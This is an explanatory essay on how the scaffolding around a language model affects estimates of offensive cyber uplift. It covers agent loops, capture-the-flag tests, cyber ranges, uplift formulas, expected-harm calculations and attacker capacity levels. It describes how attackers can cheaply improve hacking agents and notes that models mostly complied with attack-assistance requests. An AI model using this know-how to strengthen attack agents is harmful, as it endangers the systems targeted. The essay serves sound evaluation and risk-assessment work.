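# Attacker-available scaffolding as the reference point for judging offensive AI uplift

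## What a scaffold does and what uplift means

Offensive AI uplift is how much better an attacker does at breaking into computer systems with AI than without it. AI developers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), often try to estimate it by giving a language model hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. The model cannot attempt these exercises alone because it only takes in and produces text, so the testers put it inside other software, called a scaffold, that runs commands for it and returns the results. A scaffold can be a short piece of ordinary code, or it can contain a lot of expert work. Anyone using the test to judge what an attacker could do with the same model needs to know which kind of scaffold the testers used and whether attackers could have something like it.

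### One turn of the loop

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In a beginner's exercise, a model might have to find a secret string in a file somewhere on a practice computer. The scaffold first sends the model a message with the task and the required reply format. The model replies with a line of reasoning and one command, here to list the files in the current folder. The command is only text until the scaffold extracts it from the reply and runs it on the practice computer. The scaffold then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model can now use the file list to propose opening a likely file, and the exchange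 continues until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

*You don't need long context* (2026) describes two agents of this minimal type. Each lets the model issue one command at a time and adds to the conversation the printed output, any error and the return code (a number that shows whether the program ended normally). If the model mistypes a file name, for example, the next message contains the error and the model can correct the command.

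The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold also has to serve as its memory. The simple method is to resend everything each time, but on long tasks the text becomes too long for the model to take in. When rerunning failed attempts for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) limited the conversation to 200,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), dropping the oldest tool results first. Other scaffolds store notes outside the conversation and fetch them when relevant.

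The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled definitions. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) defines a scaffold as the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. This broader definition covers both of Hugging Face's terms and suits security testing, since an attacker needs both parts. A model and its scaffold together make an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison defines as a language model with tools, working towards a goal in a bounded loop.

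### What a scaffold may contain

Scaffolds differ a great deal in what they add to the bare loop. These additions are of four kinds, which take different sorts of work to produce: generic machinery, security tools, strategy written into prompts, and information about the particular target.

Generic machinery is the part of a scaffold that would work as well for bookkeeping as for hacking: the loop, the memory, the command line, the stopping rule, and any arrangement for several agents to share a job. Much of it is available ready-made. *You don't need long context* used mini-swe-agent, a published scaffold for repairing software, and generalised it only lightly to cover tasks unrelated to software engineering. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also include the machinery. Scaffolds like these, which anyone can install or subscribe to, are called off-the-shelf agents.

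Security tools are programs that professionals use to scan networks or take compiled software apart. Most predate language models, and an attacker may well have them already.

Strategy is plain-language advice on what role to play and in what order to work. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) built an attacking agent that follows two published descriptions of how intrusions unfold, the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. They gave it no script of particular attacks, but they did give it an entry point and a set of objectives, which is information about the target. Outside a test, an attacker has to collect such facts, which can be a large part of the job.

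One prompt can contain all four. *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark built on hacking competitions, gives a pair of agents a Linux machine with a command line and web search. Its prompt for one category of challenge mentions two analysis tools already on the machine, assigns one agent to plan and the other to execute, shows what a plan should look like, and describes the server to attack. The four can also overlap. Hugging Face defines a skill as a reusable package of knowledge for a multi-step task, and a skill for a security agent could easily mix strategy with tools.

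The parts of a scaffold also contribute unequally. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues that measured the parts of an improved scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the score, tools 3.3, and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools) 2.2. The new system prompt, the standing instruction the model receives, lowered the score by 2.3 points when used alone. This is one experiment on coding agents, and written advice may help more in hacking. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the system prompt provides most of a scaffold's help because it reads most like expertise.

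### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

The exercise with the secret string is a small capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security exercise in which the solver tries to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, from a vulnerable system. Producing the flag proves success, so nobody needs to watch the attempt.

That makes CTFs easy to score automatically. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tests an agent in an isolated software environment on about a hundred challenges from picoCTF, a student competition. The agent has one function for running commands and another for submitting a flag. The software compares each submission with the true flag, and if they don't match, the agent can try again or give up.

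A CTF usually tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion involves many steps across many machines. People or agents can safely practise a multi-step attack on a cyber range, which *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes as a controlled environment that emulates a realistic organisational network. AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" with 32 steps, from a first look at a corporate network to full control of it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored some ranges by the number of flags captured and others by the number of machines over which the agent had gained full control.

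Ranges tend to be easier than the networks they imitate. AISI points out that its own ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues placed AI defenders inside their ranges, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 41–100% to 0–55%.

### Uplift, baseline and threat model

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the AI and what the attacker would achieve without it, using other tools already at hand. The result without the AI is the baseline. A solved exercise doesn't establish uplift on its own, because it has to be compared with that baseline. For example, if a cook makes dinner in an hour with a recipe app and would take an hour and a quarter with cookbooks, the baseline is an hour and a quarter, and the app's uplift is the fifteen minutes saved.

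The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who do a task with access to an AI system and a relevant baseline, such as people with internet access but no AI. The result depends as much on who is tested as on which tools they use. Suppose a beginner solves two exercises out of ten unaided and six with an AI agent, while a professional solves eight unaided and nine with the same agent. The uplift is four exercises for the beginner and one for the professional, even though the professional scores higher both times.

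The number of solved exercises is only one way to measure the difference. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. One measure it proposes is the time an AI takes to complete a task compared with a human or with non-AI tools. A professional who gains little capability from an agent might still gain a lot of throughput, for instance by attacking fifty organisations in the time one used to take.

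Many published tests of hacking agents involve no human attacker. The agent works through the exercises alone, and the result is a success rate. Judging uplift from that rate also requires a baseline for comparison and a description of the person who would be using the agent.

That account is part of a threat model, an explicit description of who might attack, with what resources, against what, and by which steps. Householders make rough threat models when they buy locks, because a lock that stops a passer-by who tries door handles may be useless against a former lodger who kept a key. Rodriguez and colleagues built their threat models from records of real incidents, including more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks. They chose seven typical patterns of attack, such as phishing and malware, and looked within each for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time or skill.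 They reasoned that AI changes the threat most where it greatly reduces the time or skill a bottleneck requires. By the same reasoning, a high score on a stage that attackers already find easy is weak evidence of danger.

### A score belongs to a model and its scaffold

Elicitation is technical work to get the best performance out of a model in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, command-line access, generating several answers and keeping the best, agent scaffolds, and groups of agents that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training would have.

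A test score therefore describes a model and its scaffold together. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, so the differences in score can't be attributed entirely to how the loop was organised.

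It is unclear whether the gap shrinks as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on software-repair tasks, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Starace predicted this kind of narrowing before running the GAIA experiment but did not find it. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model tested gained the most from the structured scaffolds.

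Bulut estimated how much of the variation in coding agents' ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. In the 35 leaderboard runs where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects, 81% of the variation came from the model, 14% from the scaffold and 5% from the particular pairing. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could lie anywhere from 2 to 39%. On this evidence, the model matters most. But the full leaderboard spans October 2023 to September 2026, and three years of better models will make the model's share look large. An evaluator testing one model needs to know how far its score would move in another scaffold, and here the pairing can matter. A scaffold from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o scored 38 to 39% in two other scaffolds.

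None of these experiments involved hacking, so the size of the scaffold's effect may be different there, but performance very likely still depends on the scaffold. Signatories of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, accept that risk assessment should cover the software around a model and the computing available when it runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds when evaluating the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when evaluating a deployed product. An attacker's agent fits neither case well. Like a product, it combines a particular model with a particular scaffold, but evaluators usually cannot inspect it and have to guess at the scaffold.

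Whatever scaffold they use instead takes work to develop. According to Starace, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one study. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and notes that malicious actors differ widely in their skill at it, their knowledge of the field and their available computing power. The work can also be automated, as in *CyberEvolver* (2026), which starts from a deliberately minimal hacking agent and revises the parts of its scaffold.

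A model's score on a hacking test may depend partly on the work of people who published a free agent loop, people who wrote security tools years ago, an expert who put a plan of attack into the prompt, and a tester who described the target. Any attacker can use some of this work, but some of it may exist only inside the test. Whether it counts as hidden help depends on the reference attacker, meaning the attacker whose resources the scaffold and budget should represent.

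## When an evaluator's scaffold counts as hidden help

If experts build the scaffold and the agent inside it scores well, a sceptic can object that the experts did part of the hacking. The case for judging this objection by the reference attacker has three premises:

1. Uplift is relative to an attacker.
2. A scaffold that this attacker could have is one of the attacker's resources, whoever wrote it.
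3. A scaffold that this attacker could not have is help from the evaluators.

The same scaffold can be a fair part of a test about an intelligence agency and hidden help in a test about a novice (someone without offensive security training). The amount of expert work in a scaffold doesn't determine whether it is hidden help. A novice can install a free coding agent that may contain years of professional engineering, but a ten-line script is hidden help if it contains a password for the target that no outsider would know.

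The second premise seems reasonable even though the novice could never have written such software. A burglar's drill is one of the burglar's tools even if the burglar couldn't have designed it, and software is easier to pass on than a drill. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that academic researchers and toolmakers, who have small budgets and strong incentives to publish, produce components that others build into their own systems.

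The first premise has official backing. The European Commission's code requires developers to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to each risk scenario, and it lists scaffolding as one means of doing so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model, using the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as its foundation in May 2026.

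Both documents guard mainly against tests that are too weak. They set a minimum for elicitation, but neither limits how far the evaluators' scaffold may exceed the attacker's. That makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, because missing a danger is the worse mistake. But a deliberately generous test, called a ceiling test, doesn't estimate a novice's uplift.

To match the attacker, an evaluator also needs a description of the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one provider's rule that elicitation effort should extend to the resources of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave that provider 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail about the resources it assumed. Without that detail, an outsider can't tell whether a given scaffold is available to the attacker.

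### The subtraction

For an attacker *a*, the formula is:

uplift for *a* = (success of *a* with the model and the scaffold *a* can get) − (success of *a* with its other tools and no model)

Success here can be the number of tasks solved. Both terms must refer to the same attacker and the same tasks.

In an invented test of 100 tasks, the model solves 60 in the evaluators' scaffold. A novice solves 35 with an off-the-shelf agent, 10 with a chat window and 2 without AI. A skilled team solves 50 alone and 70 with the model in the team's own scaffold.

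| Comparison | With the model | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' scaffold, read as the novice's | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Novice with an off-the-shelf agent | 35 | 2 | 33 |
| Novice with a chat window | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Skilled team with its own scaffold | 70 | 50 | 20 |

Reading the 60 as the novice's score gives an uplift of 58 points, of which 25 come from the difference between the evaluators' scaffold and the off-the-shelf agent. Measuring the baseline more carefully wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the AI-assisted score. The right figure is 33 if the novice can install and run an agent, and 8 if they can't.

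The skilled team's scaffold is entirely its own, so its score includes no hidden help, yet its uplift is only 20. A fair scaffold therefore doesn't imply a large uplift. Using the evaluators' score for this team would instead understate its uplift, since 60 minus 50 gives 10, half the real gain.

These figures can change while the model stays the same. If the evaluators publish their scaffold and the novice can run it as well as they can, the novice's uplift rises from 33 to 58. An uplift estimate therefore needs to give the dates of both the scaffold and the model.

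A novice's baseline normally includes the internet. In the human study in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices attempted attack tasks that experts had divided into steps. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

It is less clear whether the attacker's "other tools" should include older AI models. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning the same threat actor could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft scale from Anthropic that uses a more recent baseline. The scale rates ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and a finding scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable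 time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert input.

The two baselines can give very different results. Suppose the novice could already solve 30 of the 100 tasks by running an older public model in the same off-the-shelf agent. AI as a whole still provides an uplift of 33, but the new model adds only 5. The larger figure helps show how much AI has changed the threat, and the smaller one helps show whether releasing this model would make it worse. The equivalent-harness condition matters here too, because comparing the new model in an agent with the old one in a chat window would attribute the agent's contribution to the new model.

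### Could obtain, could build, would bother

An attacker could build a scaffold or obtain an existing one, which may require only a download and enough skill to run it.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. The hypothetical attacker started with a published scaffold and an openly available model, and had eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. The attacker could let the agent try more often or for longer, have the model rewrite its own prompts or workflow, or retrain it on its own successful attempts. On challenges from picoCTF, a student competition, this budget was enough to raise the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting level. The tasks were easy and the model is now old, but it is still relevant that the improvement took so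 little compute.

Other scaffolds take far more computing to develop. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better scaffolds. It ran for seven days on 192 chips, using up to about 32,000 chip-hours, or some 4,000 times the eight chip-hours that Wei and colleagues allowed. Working with an openly available model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. Almost anyone could rent a chip for eight hours, but few attackers could pay for the longer search. However, the resulting scaffold is software, so if its makers publish it, attackers who could not have built it can still get it.

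Riegler and colleagues consider the objection that effective scaffolds require expertise, so restricting access to the best models still holds back the typical attacker. They concede this for the median attacker, since their own scaffold took months to design. They reply that state-aligned groups and organised criminals do not lack scaffolds, and that scaffolds "become commodity once published". The point about publication is stronger, because they offer no evidence about what criminal groups can build, and such groups surely differ.

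An attacker who could build a scaffold may still choose not to. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a risk assessment must consider whether attackers would adopt a tool and what they would gain from it. In its case study of language models as cyberattack assistants, the models mostly complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. The paper rated the risk as moderate because the models gave attackers only a limited practical advantage. Models have improved greatly since then, but a gang with a profitable method may still see little reason to spend weeks on a new one.

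Wei and colleagues give reasons to expect many attackers to make the effort. Attacks can be very lucrative, and attackers can usually tell at once whether one has worked, which makes it worthwhile to keep trying and improving.

An attacker's willingness to use a scaffold is best kept out of the uplift formula. Uplift is the gain if the attacker uses the scaffold, while a forecast of harm also needs the probability that they will use it. If the skilled team has a one in four chance of adopting the agent, its expected gain is 5 tasks, but its uplift is still 20. If an evaluator tests with a weaker scaffold because attackers seem uninterested in the stronger one, the score will contain a hidden guess about attackers' habits that nobody can correct without running the test again.

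### An agent's score and a person's score

The formula depends on how successful an attacker is when using the model, which can differ considerably from the score of an agent working alone. Some of the clearest measurements of this difference come from biology.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models outperformed novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks. But the models alone frequently outperformed the novices using them. People can get worse results than a model would alone if they ask the wrong thing or reject a correct answer. A trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices. According to the paper, its participants had four hours of training beforehand and may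 have done worse than more practised novices would.

So a test can give the wrong figure even when it uses exactly the scaffold the novice would use. In the invented example, the off-the-shelf agent might solve 45 tasks when the evaluators run it alone, but 35 when the novice uses it. It might solve more than 45 if a professional notices when it is stuck and redirects it.

The size of this gap probably depends on how much work the scaffold leaves to the person. A chat-window user has to carry out every command by hand and can make a mistake each time. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that an off-the-shelf agent needed only simple prompts and occasional help with stalled processes to solve challenges that had defeated nearly all the chatbot users in an earlier trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models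 for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The agent also ran newer models, so the improvement can't all be credited to the scaffold. For a novice who can start such an agent, the agent's score without human help may be a reasonable estimate of what the two can do together on prepared exercises. It is a poorer guide to a whole attack, in which the person may still have to choose a victim and make use of whatever the agent finds.

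### Risk and credit for autonomy

Evaluators can determine which scaffold to include in a risk estimate by specifying the attacker. But anyone comparing models or tracking how independent they have become also needs to know how much of the work the model did by itself, which can't be determined from the choice of attacker.

Riegler and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the model's work from the scaffold's. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine security flaws in it. Their full system combined a very small model with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs, and a standard tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop. When they removed the handcrafted parts, the same model could not trigger any of the flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them but correctly identified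 the type of flaw for only one.

The researchers had repeatedly revised the system against these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. They base their argument on the gap between the two versions, which used the same model and the same target. That gap shows that very little of the success came from the model.

The model's uplift, which is calculated separately, is also small here. Conventional parts of the system accounted for seven of the nine flaws, so an attacker who had the whole system could probably have found at least seven with the model switched off. Those seven belong in that attacker's baseline, which leaves an uplift of at most two. The same reasoning applies to any ordinary security tool inside a scaffold: if the attacker already has the tool, it should be included both in the baseline and in the result with the model.

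A model's uplift can be greater than the credit it deserves for solving tasks by itself, though. Suppose an expert has published a plan of attack. A novice with the plan but no AI can't carry it out and solves no tasks, and the model without the plan loses its way and also solves none. With both the plan and the model, the novice solves 40. The model's uplift for a novice who can download the plan is 40, because that novice already had the plan and solved nothing with it. But it would be wrong to say that the model can solve 40 such tasks by itself, since it needed the expert's plan.

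*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a study of agents that select training data, similarly distinguishes open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from heavily scaffolded tasks, which test whether it can carry out and adapt a method it is given. The study recommends reporting scores at several levels of scaffolding, from an open instruction through broad prompts and lists of skills to a fully scripted procedure. Evaluators of hacking ability could do the same. They could then judge risk by the score at the level the attacker could reach, and use the fall in performance towards the open instruction to see how much the model depends on guidance.

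Wei and colleagues say they barred their imaginary attacker from using outside knowledge because it would make it harder to tell whether the model had contributed to the danger. They were thinking partly of legal liability, where it matters which party caused a harm. But real attackers can read manuals and download better tools, so the restriction probably makes the result an underestimate of what an attacker could achieve.

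*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* recommends that toolmakers test each scaffold with at least two models to distinguish the scaffold's contribution from the model's. This takes little effort and is informative, but it can't determine exactly how much each contributed when neither achieves anything without the other, as with the expert's plan.

### When the gain is cost or speed

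Skilled attackers may gain mainly in speed and cost. The invented team solves 20 more tasks with the model, but it might also finish its original 50 in a tenth of the time, which a count of solved tasks wouldn't show. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of attack scenarios, experts mostly use language models to work faster, while non-experts increasingly rely on them to plan, troubleshoot and coordinate the work. Models may also help skilled attackers solve more tasks. SecurityBrief UK reports that in one hacking competition, the top teams with AI solved 27% of challenges, compared with 16% for the top teams without it.

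Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their 2025 framework around the cost of attacks. Finding an unknown flaw or working out how to exploit it has traditionally taken so much time and expertise that only well-resourced attackers could mount complex attacks. They believe advanced AI threatens to remove that barrier, and they proposed tracking attack costs much as economists track inflation, by following the price of a "basket" of typical attacks.

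They looked for the bottlenecks in their seven attack patterns by using timelines of real breaches and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. They then proposed testing AI on those stages and measuring completion time, how reliably the AI performs a task, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. These results would be combined into a single score for the change in cost. This is in effect the uplift formula with cost in place of success, so it still requires the attacker's baseline.

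Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, allowing it up to 30 commands per challenge. The model solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It did best on operational security, such as avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40% of the time. Its success rate for exploiting vulnerabilities was 6.25%. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly offered attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities.

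The result is now out of date. Riegler and colleagues report that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of AISI's range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The method is still more useful than the score, but the experiment applied only part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues inferred possible cost reductions from the solve rates and did not time attackers with and without the model. They ran the challenges in two scaffolds, their own and one from the company that wrote the challenges, to check that the findings were consistent. This guards against the quirks of a single scaffold, but it doesn't show what a particular attacker could do, because professionals built both scaffolds and neither was meant to represent an attacker's resources.

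*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) directly measures one part of the cost, the agent's spending on the model. It counts a challenge as solved at a given budget only if that spending stayed within the budget, which shows how much success each extra dollar buys. On Cybench, a collection of CTFs, success rose steadily with spending. To estimate uplift from these results, an evaluator also needs the price of doing the work without AI. Suppose an agent completes a task for $20 and a hired specialist charges $2,000. An attacker who could already afford the specialist saves 99% of the cost but could have completed the task anyway, while an attacker with only $100 can now complete a task they couldn't have paid the specialist to do.

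Cheaper attacks can also mean more attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines volume uplift as the number of attackers using AI times the attempts each makes, divided by the same product without AI. If 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year without AI, and 15 groups each make 60 with it, the total rises from 200 to 900, a volume uplift of 4.5. If the success rate per attempt stayed the same, there would be 4.5 times as many successful attacks. AI doesn't necessarily increase volume for every type of attacker. In the study's models, the AI of the time slightly lowered the number of attacks by one highly capable class of espionage group.

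The study also considers target uplift, where AI lets a group that used to attack small organisations attack larger and perhaps better-defended ones. It found no simple equation for this. A group could change targets while its number of attempts and success rate stayed the same, so neither figure would show the change.

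## Choosing the attacker and describing its resources

An evaluator has to decide which attacker the scaffold should match. The candidates range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and uplift figures alone aren't enough to choose between them. In the invented test of 100 tasks, the model helped a novice with an off-the-shelf agent complete 33 more tasks and a skilled team complete 20 more. But the novice and the team would attack different victims, at different rates, and do very different amounts of damage.

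### Most helped, most harmful or most likely

An evaluator could pick the attacker who gains most from the model, the one who can do the most harm, or the one most likely to attack. Each choice is reasonable, but the three are often different people.

Picking the attacker who gains most follows naturally from the definition of uplift. This usually means choosing people with little skill, since they have the most to gain from outside help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in AI developers' safety policies. In its September 2025 policy, Google DeepMind expects "low to medium resourced actors" to get the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But a novice who goes from solving none of a set of beginners' exercises to solving half has gained a lot, and may still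 be no threat to a company that keeps its software up to date. The rule is also circular, because the evaluator needs to know every attacker's uplift before choosing whose uplift to measure.

The attacker who can do the most harm is usually a state agency. In its passage on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's April 2026 policy refers to the "strongest and most plausible threat actors" outside any credible system of governance. But an agency with hundreds of specialists may gain little from an AI model. If it does no better with the model than without it, the harm it can do isn't a reason to restrict the model.

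Identifying the most likely attacker starts with records of past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* partly took this approach in choosing its nine attack scenarios, favouring ones that had been common in the past, such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) aimed at companies. Such records are solid evidence about existing criminals, but they leave out people who wanted to attack and didn't know how. If a model removes that obstacle, these new attackers will appear in the records only after they have caused damage.

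### Adding up the expected harm

Each of these rules considers only one part of the harm that a model could add. Multiplying the parts together gives a total that the evaluator can compare across attackers:

added harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × added chance of success × damage per successful attack

The added chance of success is the attacker's uplift, measured here on real attacks instead of exercises. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 novices each attempt one attack a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The model raises the novices' chance of success by one percentage point. Another 20 skilled teams each make ten attempts a year, and each success does $5 million of damage. The model raises the teams' chance of success by five percentage points.

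| Attackers | Attempts a year | Added chance | Added successes | Damage each | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 novices | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| 20 skilled teams | 200 | 5% | 10 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 10,000 novices, higher uplift | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | $50,000 | $100 million |

At first the teams account for ten times as much added harm as the novices, although the novices make 50 times as many attempts. If the novices' added chance rises to 20%, perhaps because someone publishes a scaffold they can use, the novices account for more added harm than the teams.

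The two totals are equal when the novices' added chance is 10%. This break-even point reduces the problem of circularity, because the evaluator only needs to know whether the novices' uplift is likely to be above or below ten points, and a small trial might be enough to tell. With totals of $50 million and $100 million, an evaluator who has the resources for two matched tests should probably run both rather than ignore the lower-ranked attacker.

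This simple version assumes the model changes only the chance of success. If it also makes attacks cheaper, the teams may attack more often. The evaluator then has to subtract the total harm without the model from the total harm with it. Suppose the teams' chance of success rises from 20% to 25%, as in the table, while their attempts rise from 10 to 15 a year. The total harm rises from $200 million to $375 million, an increase of $175 million instead of the $50 million the simple version gives.

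An average can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Ten thefts of $5 million each have the same expected loss, $50 million, as a 1% chance of a $5 billion disaster. A government may care far more about the disaster, and could reasonably ask for a test of the attacker who could cause the worst one, even if another attacker's expected total is higher.

### Who would actually use the model

The sum should count only the attackers who would use the model. If a quarter of the skilled teams adopted it, their added harm would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million, and the novices' added harm would exceed that once their added chance passed just 2.5%.

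*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* lists four factors that encourage attackers to adopt an AI tool: it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill, or helps them avoid detection (or at least doesn't make detection more likely). These factors matter to different attackers, since lower costs attract criminals who already run a business and ease of use attracts opportunists with little experience.

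The paper's example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Language models write fluent messages cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. The likely explanation is that writing the messages had never been the hard part, although criminals may also have been slow to adopt the new tools. These figures are too old to show how criminals use AI now, but they show that a model can be good at a task without attracting many attackers.

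Scaffolds affect adoption too. The same paper observed in 2025 that building hacking agents often required custom scaffolding and great skill, and predicted wider use if that changed. An easily available scaffold can therefore increase expected harm both by making each attempt more likely to succeed and by increasing the number of people who try.

### How well anyone can estimate the terms

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates these terms for nine scenarios, each combining a class of attacker with a type of target and a method. For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it.

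The study treated an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. An AI model that raises the middle step to 80% doubles the overall chance to 20%. Estimators were told which benchmark tasks an AI could solve and used this to judge how much it would help with each step.

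With the AI of October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs and fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies. Otherwise, the study found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, which counts against choosing a novice as the attacker by default.

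The evidence is weak, however. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The comparison across all nine scenarios relies on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to play five kinds of security expert. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two apparent falls may also be partly due to the simulated experts, who tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

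The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This makes it harder to choose a reference attacker, because those quantities can easily decide which attacker ranks first. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, the calculation is more useful for finding which assumption the choice depends on than for producing a reliable total.

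### RAND's five levels

A description such as "a skilled criminal team" omits most of what determines the scaffold the attacker could have, including its staff, time, money and equipment. The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, in a report on preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full.

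| Level | People | Time | Budget | Already in place | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists' attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals' attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Attacks by well-known criminal groups or by insiders |
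| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The figures describe the upper end of each level, which for OC1 is a person with some professional expertise. A novice also belongs in OC1 but is less capable, so a test built around the more experienced attacker would overestimate what a novice could do.

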